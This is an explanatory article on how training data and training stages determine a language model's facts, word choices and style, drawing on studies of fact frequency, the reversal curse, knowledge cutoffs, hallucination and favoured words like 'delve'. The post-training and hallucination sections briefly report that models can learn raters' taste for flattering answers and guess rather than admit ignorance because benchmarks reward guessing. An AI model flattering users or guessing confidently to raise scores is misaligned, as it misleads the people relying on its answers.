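# How training data determines a language model's knowledge, vocabulary and response style

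## Training stages, and what "determined by the data" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text, or token. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The network computes the probabilities using its parameters, which are numbers that start out random. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the probabilities fit a body of examples. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026).

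What a model can recount about Darwin, and how its answers sound, come from the training examples or from the procedure that fitted the model's parameters to them. Nobody enters facts or style rules into the parameters by hand. People often shorten this to "the data determines the model", which could mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how training works and who supplies the examples.

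### Tokens and the next-token loss

Models read and predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words because English makes up so much of the training text, while words in other languages break into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Small tokens can spell out any unfamiliar word, so no input falls wholly outside the vocabulary.

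Given the context "So long and thanks for", the model in Jurafsky and Martin's running illustration assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Training takes a passage that somebody has already written and checks, at each position, how much probability the model gave to the token that really comes next. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss. Averaged over a passage of $T$ tokens it is

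$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the actual token at position $t$. A probability of 1 for the right token costs nothing, 0.44 costs 0.82 (with natural logarithms) and 0.08 costs 2.53. An algorithm, the optimiser, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average. The text supplies its own right answers, so nobody has to label it.

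A toy corpus shows what this loss rewards. Suppose "the cat" occurs four times, and "sat" follows it three times and "slept" once. If the model gives "sat" a probability of $p$ and "slept" the rest, its average loss at those four positions is

$$L(p) = -\tfrac{3}{4}\log p - \tfrac{1}{4}\log(1-p)$$

The derivative is zero at $p = 0.75$, where the loss is 0.56. An even split gives a loss of 0.69. Putting 0.99 on "sat" gives a very low loss three times out of four, but the loss on the fourth is so high that the average is 1.16. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text, which is also the result counting gives. A real network only comes near this optimum, because it uses the same parameters for every context and training stops at some point.

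### Pretraining: text that people wrote for other reasons

Pretraining runs this procedure over trillions of tokens. Most of the text comes from the web, where people wrote it as news stories, patents, FAQ pages or forum posts, not as training data for a language model. Jurafsky and Martin point out that people from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of it.

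Developers then filter the data. They use classifiers to score each document's quality, often by how closely it resembles Wikipedia or books, and other software to remove duplicates and text that looks toxic. These filters make systematic mistakes. Current toxicity classifiers wrongly flag harmless text by speakers of African American English, so a filter can reduce that dialect's share of the data without anyone intending it.

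Few companies publish their corpora, so the exceptions are valuable. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data for every training stage of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. According to the weights listed in *SwaFlow* (2026), the pretraining corpus is 76% web pages, nearly 14% scientific PDFs and 7% code. Mathematics and preprints make up most of the rest, and Wikipedia accounts for 0.04% of the corpus.

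The Olmo team followed pretraining with midtraining, a shorter run on 100 billion tokens of selected material, and then a run on long documents. They deliberately included example instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data. A base model, one that has had no post-training, may therefore have already trained on a fair amount of assistant-like text, so post-training may not account for all of a finished model's chatty style.

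### Post-training: example answers and ratings

A base model continues the text it is given, even when that text is a request. *Post-training*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's book, reproduces an early example of a GPT model failing to answer a request for this reason. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old," which is a reasonable guess at the next line if the request came from a list of exercises.

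Instruction tuning deals with this by training on requests paired with good answers. The loss is the same as before, but *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) defines it as a sum over only the answer's tokens, with the request as context, so the model learns to produce answers and not requests. The training text also has different authors. Volunteers may write the examples by hand, as when 3,000 fluent speakers of 65 languages contributed 204,000 examples to the Aya dataset. More often, developers use templates to turn existing datasets of questions, translations or summaries into examples. They also turn guidelines once written for human annotators into prompts, from which a language model generates examples. Increasingly, they have models help at every step, so a new model can learn what counts as a good answer from an older model's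 output.

In preference tuning the data takes another form, a judgment between answers. A rater gets two or more answers to one prompt and picks the better. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, annotators ranked four answers at a time, and each ranking yielded six pairs. Votes on Reddit or Stack Exchange can stand in for paid raters, and so can another language model. A common next step is to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$ such that

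$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. The language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. To stop the model from chasing reward at the expense of everything it learned earlier, the objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

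$$\text{average reward} - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart their probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a reward model. It trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one, both relative to the starting model.

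The toy corpus shows that a small difference in score can change a model's probabilities a lot, even though the pretraining text stays the same. The model that maximises the objective multiplies each of its old probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and "slept" scores 0.2 higher than "sat", the odds of "slept" go up by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and its probability rises from 0.25 to 0.71.

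Lambert stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the answer raters choose is only better than the alternatives they were shown, and that all of the answers may be wrong. Raters also have preferences that their instructions don't ask for, such as favouring long answers or ones that flatter the user, and the model can learn these preferences. Outsiders know less about this data than about any other training data. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

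Many developers add a last round of reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers. People or models supply the problems, and the model learns from text it writes, with rewards from the checking program. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same order of stages as Olmo 3: pretraining, midtraining, instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining total. However, the "slept" example suggests that a stage's token count is a poor guide to its influence.

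### Sampling: from probabilities to words

A trained model outputs probabilities for the next token, and a decoding rule uses them to choose one. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while random sampling draws each token according to its probability. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Purely random sampling tends to make text incoherent, because there are so many unlikely tokens that the chance of drawing one of them is sizeable.

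Temperature is the usual compromise. The network's last step produces a score $u_i$ for each token, and the sampling rule divides the scores by a number $\tau$ before converting them:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

This amounts to raising each original probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling. At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes. At $\tau = 0.5$ the toy model's 0.75 and 0.25 become 0.5625 and 0.0625, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. In a hundred completions of "the cat", "sat" now appears about 90 times, compared with the 75 expected from the corpus. Greedy decoding always gives "sat". So even a perfectly trained model can use a word more often than its data did, because of a setting that a developer or user chose after training.

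### A phrase that the corpus lacks

If "lynx" occurs in the corpus but never directly after "the", estimating the next word after "the lynx" from counts gives zero divided by zero. Such gaps are not rare. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a corpus that contains "ruby" and "slippers" but happens to lack "ruby slippers", and they note that even the whole web is too small for reliable counts of entire sentences.

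If "the lynx" never appears in the corpus, a model needs some other basis for predicting the next word. One old method adds one to every count, so "of" is as likely to come next as "sat" or any other word in the vocabulary. Another ignores the context and uses each word's overall frequency. A neural network usually does something more sensible. If "lynx" and "cat" appear in similar contexts elsewhere in the corpus, training tends to give them similar internal representations, so the network gives more probability to words that often follow "cat", such as "sat" and "slept". But the training loss is the same whichever of these predictions a model makes, because it has no term for a phrase that never appeared. The prediction therefore depends on how the model's architecture and optimiser generalise from the text it was trained on.

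### Dependence, resemblance and sufficiency

Saying that the data determined an output may mean that the output depended on the data, so that different data would have produced a different output. Counterfactual retraining tests this by training on the original corpus and again on an altered one, with everything else held fixed, and comparing the outputs. Changing the random seed can also change outputs, so the difference between the two sets of runs has to be larger than the difference between repeated runs on the same corpus.

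A model's output can also depend on its data to different degrees. Swapping the toy counts, so that "slept" leads three to one, changes the greedy output from "sat" to "slept". Deleting a single "sat" sentence instead lowers the probability of "sat" from 0.75 to 0.67, but greedy decoding still outputs "sat". The output word therefore depends on the corpus, but not on any one sentence in it.

Resemblance is the claim that the output looks like the data. Researchers can test it by comparing word frequencies or searching for matching passages, without retraining the model. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with simple counting models, one set built from Shakespeare and another from the *Wall Street Journal*. The sentences generated by the two sets do not overlap, and each set sounds like its source. The Shakespeare model that uses the previous three words produces "It cannot be but so", a phrase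 from *King John*, because its corpus contains only six continuations of "It cannot be". The comparison also shows dependence, because only the corpus differed between the two sets.

Dependence on the data and resemblance to it do not always occur together. Greedy decoding of the toy model depends on the corpus, but its output does not resemble the corpus, because it produces "sat" 100% of the time instead of 75%. A stock phrase in an output may match a particular web page exactly without depending on that page, because thousands of other pages contain the same phrase.

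Sufficiency, by far the strongest claim, holds that the data alone determines the output, regardless of the architecture, the order of training or the random seed. Testing it means keeping the data fixed, varying everything else, and checking whether the models still produce the same output. jbetker (2023) asserted sufficiency outright in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, after about a year of training generative models at OpenAI. The post claims that model behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and that any model with enough parameters and training time converges to the same point. It offers personal experience but no measurements, and the specific comparisons it mentions are between image generators.

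For "the cat", the claim that the data determines the model's predictions is close to a theorem, because any architecture flexible enough to reach the minimum of the loss will arrive at 0.75 and 0.25. The condition about reaching the minimum matters, since a different estimation rule can give a very different answer from identical counts. Jurafsky and Martin show that in a small corpus of restaurant queries, adding one to every count lowers the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26. The claim also applies only to probabilities, because the sampled text depends on the temperature, which is not part of the data. Reinforcement learning complicates matters further because the model generates its own training text at that stage, so two runs with the same prompts and the same reward model will not train on the same answers. The theorem does not help with "the lynx", which never occurs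 in the data. The exact wording of most long prompts has never occurred before either, and the only way to find out whether different models agree on them is to train the models.

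## How facts in text become a model's knowledge

A language model can answer "In what city was the poet Dante born?" even if that question never appears word for word in its training corpus. It can do so if training on sentences about Dante has raised the probability of "Florence" after the question. This depends on how often the corpus states the fact, how varied the wording is, and in which order the sentences mention Dante and Florence. Researchers can test each factor by inventing facts, adding them to a corpus and measuring what a model recalls.

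### How often the corpus mentions a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran software over 2.1 terabytes of pretraining text to record which people, places and things each document mentioned. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The counts are rough, since only 33% of the 300 matching documents they checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question, though another 27% had something relevant.

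The 176-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open model, correctly answered 25% of questions that had about 10 matching documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had 10,000. Questions with few matching documents don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who were given the relevant text did best on them.

Kandpal and colleagues also tried counterfactual retraining. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus, picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that matched one of those questions (about 30% of the corpus) and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had matched many documents but hardly changed on questions that had matched few, most of which the first model had already got wrong. The second model also had 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse in general and may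 explain a little of the drop.

The pattern holds in a newer model with an open corpus. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared fact frequency with recall at six points in the training of OLMo, the predecessor of Olmo 3. After about 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was 0.93, so going from 10 mentions to 100 raises the probability of recall about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

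When a model's training corpus is secret, researchers have to use fact counts from an open one. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) studies Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 using counts from Dolma, the corpus behind OLMo. There is some support for this substitution, since Kandpal and colleagues found that ranking trivia questions by such counts gave much the same order in five corpora, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. They also concluded from these correlations that collecting more text won't help much if rare facts are rare everywhere. Extrapolating from BLOOM, they estimated that a model would need roughly a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts.

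### What each exposure adds

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park et al., 2024) examines the effect of single exposures to a fact. The researchers resumed training OLMo models from saved checkpoints and added passages about fictional things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, to the ordinary pretraining data. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either in identical words or paraphrased, and others appeared only once. At each step, the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the last words of test sentences. Some of these sentences were taken from the passage, some reworded it, and some combined several of its statements.

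Every exposure raised the log probability almost at once, and then the gain faded until the next one. The first exposure added the most. Copied sentences gained more than reworded ones, and sentences that combined statements gained least. If $R(t)$ is the fraction of the gain that survives $t$ steps after its peak, the fading follows

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

so the model loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. (Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although what they fit is a straight line against the logarithm of time.) For copied sentences in the 7-billion-parameter model, partway through pretraining, $a$ was 0.25 after identical repetitions and 0.21 after paraphrases. Identical text gave the bigger jump and faded faster, and by 2,000 steps the two had ended up at about the same level.

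The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one. But a model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than it had at 170 billion, so a longer pretraining run does not seem to make a model quicker at picking up facts. Chang and colleagues suggest that larger and more diverse corpora help because more facts come up often enough for the gains to add up. If each gain disappears before the next mention, the model never learns the fact, however long training lasts. They call the longest workable gap between mentions the learnability threshold. They extrapolated it from ten mentions of invented passages, and it depends on the training setup. Cutting the number of sequences per step from 2,048 to 128 made the threshold dozens of times shorter.

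### Thresholds in data mixtures

Forgetting is one reason a model might never retain a rare fact. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found another: the text containing the fact can make up too small a share of the training data. They mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and varied the biographies' share. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when the share was 25% or less, and steadily more as it rose above 30%. Recall stayed near zero at a 20% share even when they extended training until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

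Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training uses it wherever it lowers the average loss most. A birth date that comes up once in a billion tokens lowers the loss less than a common pattern in web text does. A small model therefore stores none of the biographies, and a larger one, with capacity left over after the common patterns, stores most of them. If the loss on web text falls with model size $M$ as $M^{-\alpha}$, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

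$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

In the experiment, the rarity of the facts a model could learn grew with model size to the power of 1.15, compared with the 1.28 that the theory predicted. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are roughly 14 times rarer. Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 show a similar trend, with Wikipedia page views used as a proxy for how often facts appear.

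Removing facts from the training data can increase the number a model learns. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies mixed with web text recalled almost none of the biographies. When Gu and colleagues randomly deleted nearly half of them, so that the rest appeared more often, accuracy rose to about 40%.

Kandpal's 2022 comparison based on document counts could not separate the effect of a fact's number of mentions from the effect of its share of the text, because the two rise together within one corpus. The 3,000 wasted exposures do separate them, and they suggest that no fixed number of mentions is enough for a model to learn a fact. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be less sharp in real corpora, where some facts are harder to learn than others.

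Uneven frequencies also have an advantage. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on biographies alone and found that they learned in three phases. A model first learns general statistics, such as which universities are common. Its progress then stalls for a time nearly proportional to the number of people, and it learns which university each person attended only after the stall. During the stall, the network develops the internal connections that carry information from a person's name to the place in the text where the model predicts a fact about them. When the researchers supplied these connections from a fully trained model, the stall disappeared. The stall was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, so a few famous names may help a model start learning about obscure people.

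### Stored but not retrievable

A model may recite a sentence and still fail a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with 100,000 invented people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, and used the employer's location as a sixth attribute. Each person got one six-sentence biography, with the attributes always in the same order. A 124-million-parameter model trained from scratch on these biographies learned them almost perfectly, getting the first token of an attribute right more than 99% of the time.

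They then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. It had memorised these people's biographies but had never trained on questions about them. It answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. A model more than five times larger, trained for 1,350 passes over the biographies, failed as well. What helped was changing the pretraining text:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
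|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

When the model has to predict the employer, the context already contains the person's name, birth date, birth city, university and major. The other details identify the person as well as the name does, and the next-token loss is the same whichever of them the prediction relies on. A model can therefore learn something like "whoever was born on October 2, 1996 and studied at MIT works at Meta", which doesn't help it answer a question that gives only the name. Shuffling the sentences prevents this because the employer sometimes comes right after the name, so the model has to predict it from the name alone.

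Allen-Zhu and Li checked this explanation by training a simple classifier to read the employer from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, accuracy was about 2% until just before the employer's name, but with five shuffled versions it was close to 100% immediately after the person's name. With the single wording, the classifier did best on the birth date, at 33%, which always came right after the name.

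A fact that appears in 10,000 web documents is usually worded in thousands of ways, so some of the apparent effect of frequency may come from variety. When some people in the experiment had several varied biographies, answers about the people with only one improved too. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions and answers into pretraining instead of saving them for fine-tuning, accuracy reached 86.6% even with one biography per person. The example instructions in Olmo 3's midtraining data may have a similar effect.

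### Two bits per parameter

Random attributes also let researchers measure how much a model knows. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities carries $\log_2 67{,}200 \approx 16$ bits of information, and a university chosen from 300 carries about 8.2. In a later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) calculate that one person's attributes, including gender, carry 47.6 bits in total. The loss on the attribute tokens determines how many of these bits a model gets credit for, from none if it only guesses to all of them if it always predicts the right values. Adding the bits from a similar calculation for the names, then dividing the total by the number of parameters, gives the model's capacity ratio.

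One study trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, the best models stored a little over 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Architecture made little difference at 1,000 exposures. Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 also made little difference, but rounding them to 4 reduced storage to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

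At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. That is enough for the attributes of about 290 million of these invented people, leaving their names aside. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that it exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. (A better-known estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter measures the memorisation of arbitrary data, not facts that a model can use.)

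The 7-billion figure is extrapolated from much smaller models and assumes very favourable data. When seven out of every eight training tokens were junk, a model's capacity for useful facts seen 100 times each fell by a factor of 20. This fits the explanation by Gu and colleagues that web text and the biographies share a limited capacity. Putting a special token at the start of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of 2, which suggests that a label as simple as a site's domain name can affect which facts a model stores. For rare facts in ordinary web text, the practical limit is probably far below 1.75 gigabytes.

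### The reversal curse

Even after training on varied wordings of a fact, a model may still fail to produce a name from its description if the name always came first. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on facts about invented celebrities. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the name always came first for one group of celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description always came first for another. When a prompt reversed the order used in training, the right completion was no more likely than a random one.

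The next-token loss may again explain this. Training on the Barrington sentence raises the probability of the film given the director. But the model predicts the director's name only at the start of the sentence, before the film is mentioned, so the loss does not train it to predict the director given the film. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared several training objectives on four reversal tests and found that success required this missing signal, in which the model has to predict the first entity.

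A fair test of whether a model can reverse a fact uses the inverse relation, such as "was directed by" for "directed". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, "Paris is a city" doesn't make "A city is Paris" a sensible completion.

Later experiments suggest that the reversal curse is not a hard limit on left-to-right models, although some researchers took it as a sign that these models memorise strings and cannot learn the underlying relation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanked-out text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%, and that a different fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu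 and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their results on reversal tasks. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the fine-tuning data and raised a 1-billion-parameter left-to-right model's score from near zero to 50%.

Even so, a model that passes may not have learned the relation as a single fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues found little sign of a shared representation in the models that succeeded, which seemed to store the forward and reverse directions separately. If so, the remedies work by teaching the model a second fact.

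Golovneva and colleagues argue that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may appear in only one direction. These experiments don't show how much the curse affects the largest models of 2026. A frontier model that correctly names a film's director may have trained on sentences that state the fact in both directions, so testing it on famous people would reveal little about the curse.

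### Why a model's knowledge stops before its stated cutoff

Developers usually state one knowledge cutoff, the date when they stopped gathering text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from the effective cutoff, the date that a model's knowledge of a particular source matches. They estimate it by testing the model on successive versions of the source and finding the best fit, which doesn't require access to the training data. Effective cutoffs often differed greatly from stated ones, and a single model could have different effective cutoffs for different sources.

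Frequency probably accounts for much of the gap. People go on writing about an event for years, so at the cutoff a corpus has few documents about the last few months. A new web crawl also picks up old pages and old copies of pages. If three of four documents naming a country's president still give the previous one, greedy decoding will tend to produce the old name every time, as it did with "sat" in the toy corpus, even though the new name is in the training data.

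*LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that the instructions and preference data used in post-training also contain time-specific information, so a finished model can know isolated facts from after its pretraining corpus ends. The release date is a firm upper limit on the cutoff of a model with downloadable weights, but a less reliable one for a model available only through a company's servers. All this makes any cutoff hard to verify, including that of a model meant to know nothing after some historical date.

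Training a finished model on recent facts can damage what it already knows. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly corrupted its stored facts about the people it had learned about earlier.

### Facts that occur once

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts when asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, and told to answer only if it knew. None of the dates was in the right season. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a theorem connecting false answers to the number of facts that occur once in the training data.

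Take a corpus with $N$ statements of people's birthdays, and let the singleton rate $\text{sr}$ be the number of people who appear in exactly one statement, divided by $N$. An old statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate, says that this rate is also roughly the chance that the next statement drawn from the same source will be about somebody new. So if $\text{sr}$ is 20%, about 20% of questions drawn in the same way will concern people whom the corpus never mentions. Nothing in the corpus hints at their birthdays, and a model that answers anyway will nearly always be wrong. The theorem says that, with probability at least 99%,

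$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the rate of false answers, $|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers available to any question (364 for a birthday) and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, meaning how far the model's probabilities are from matching the data. With 100 million statements, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18%. With only a million statements, the third term grows to 0.12 and the guarantee shrinks to about 8%.

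The first version of the bound, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out prompts and "I don't know" answers. In simulations from *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), false answers rose roughly in line with the share of facts that occur once in the training data, as predicted. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and, in some cases, halved the false answers.

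The theorem applies to base models, which tend to be well calibrated because the pretraining loss rewards calibration. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never make a false claim. They think false answers persist after post-training partly because of how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's score.

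Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that even an uncalibrated model will, with high probability, give some probability to false statements if it gives any to statements outside its training data. Their proof assumes, as the original 2023 framework does, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The 2025 theorem assumes that correct answers are random and unrelated to one another.

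The main weakness of this approach is its assumption that known facts don't make some unseen facts more plausible than others. That is fair for birthdays, but in chemistry, known compounds make some unseen compounds far more plausible than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop the assumption. They suppose that the training data leaves a set of plausible candidates, each true with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected ratio of true to false statements that a model produces from this set then lies between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$. If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the expected ratio is one discovery for every false statement.

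In experiments with two open-weight model families, models trained on data with a larger share of single-occurrence facts consistently made more discoveries. One task was to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and the other was to propose changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. A large share of single-occurrence facts can therefore help a model that looks for new materials, even though it hurts one that answers questions about birthdays.

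### Answers that no single document states

Uzunoglu and colleagues counted a discovery only when the model exactly reproduced an answer from a test set dated after its knowledge cutoff. If the cutoffs were accurate, these answers never appeared in the training data, so how often they were mentioned can't explain why the models got them right, although the frequency of related facts may.

The trivia studies reveal little about whether a model can combine facts from separate documents, because of how the researchers chose the questions. Kandpal and colleagues discarded any question whose subject and answer never appeared together in a document, because they thought the software had probably made a mistake. But those are also the questions a model could answer only by combining documents, such as one that gives a poet's birthplace as a village and another that places the village in Tuscany.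 Chang and colleagues' experiment is more relevant because it tested sentences that combined several statements, but those statements were all in the same passage. The model still gained less per exposure on these sentences than on sentences copied from the passage, though in most conditions the gain also faded more slowly.

A model can also reach an answer that the corpus does not contain by learning a procedure. Gu and colleagues trained models on worked examples of finding the slope between two points, with coordinates drawn at random from 0 to 99. There are nearly 100 million such pairs of points, so a small model that solves new ones has most likely learned the method. As with the biographies, there was a threshold, and models trained on a mixture with too small a share of slope examples could not do the task at all. Performance therefore still depended on frequency, but on how often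 the method appeared in training rather than how often any particular answer did.

A model can also fail to use a method it is capable of using. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1. If the two had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the difference came from how R1 used what it had learned. Counting documents that mention the answer would not have predicted this difference, and finding the documents that R1's method came from is a much harder data attribution problem.

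## Why models favour certain words

Pretraining pushes a model's word frequencies towards those of its corpus, because the next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text. A base model should therefore write "delve" about as often as people do in similar passages. Chat models write it many times more often, and most researchers who study their vocabulary are trying to find out which training stage is responsible.

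### How well a corpus fits a target text

Unigram cross-entropy (UCE) measures how well the word frequencies in a corpus fit those in another text, such as a test. If $Q(w)$ is word $w$'s share of the target text and $P(w)$ is its share of the corpus, then

$$\text{UCE}(Q,P) = -\sum_{w} Q(w)\log_2 P(w) = H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

$H(Q)$, the entropy of the target text, is the same for every corpus, so any difference in UCE between corpora comes from $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the mismatch between the word frequencies of the corpus and those of the target. At a UCE of 11 bits, a common value for web corpora and standard tests, a typical word of the target makes up about one in 2,000 words of the corpus. Each one-bit drop in UCE doubles that share. Word order doesn't affect UCE, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same score.

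Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, used the same training recipe to train models from scratch on different web corpora, then tested them without any post-training. On most tests, a model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. For models with 3.36 billion parameters, UCE correctly predicted how three corpora would rank on each of eight tests. FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages, did best on school science questions. C4, an older corpus with a poorer reputation, beat it on four tests of everyday common sense, where C4's word frequencies fitted better. All the corpora contained nearly every word in the tests but differed in how often those words appeared.

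These corpora also differ in genre and in how their makers filtered them, so Kim and colleagues ran a second experiment within a single corpus, DCLM. They ranked its documents by how well their words fitted seven of the tests, kept the top 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens from each selection. As UCE fell, accuracy on the seven tests rose almost linearly, by about 14 percentage points per bit (correlation -0.997). Accuracy on four tests not used in the ranking showed no such trend. When they repeated the experiment on FineWeb-Edu, the slope was only about 8 points per bit.

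The correlation of -0.997 comes from five points along one ranking of one corpus, and it does not show that word frequencies caused the gains. Documents that use the words of a science test tend to be about science, so the filter changed the topics and facts in the training data along with the vocabulary. When Kim and colleagues removed documents that shared long word sequences with the tests and trained again, 3.4 of the 4.1 points gained from the strictest filter remained, so leaked test questions explain little of the effect. But the filter used the tests' own words, so Kim and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound. UCE also did not predict how corpora would rank on tests of grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English.

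The experiment's main limitation for explaining favourite words is that it measured models' accuracy, not the words they write. It also tested only base models, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether the effect survives post-training.

### The puzzle of "delve"

In 2020, "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in the abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical research. By early 2024, after researchers had begun writing with ChatGPT, the figure was 14.38, nearly 70 times higher. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Kobak and colleagues that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

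In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) tried to identify the words that ChatGPT was spreading. They started with the words whose use in PubMed had risen most since 2020 and discarded those with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 unexplained ones. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in ChatGPT's versions than in the originals. These included "delve", "intricate", "underscores" and "showcasing".

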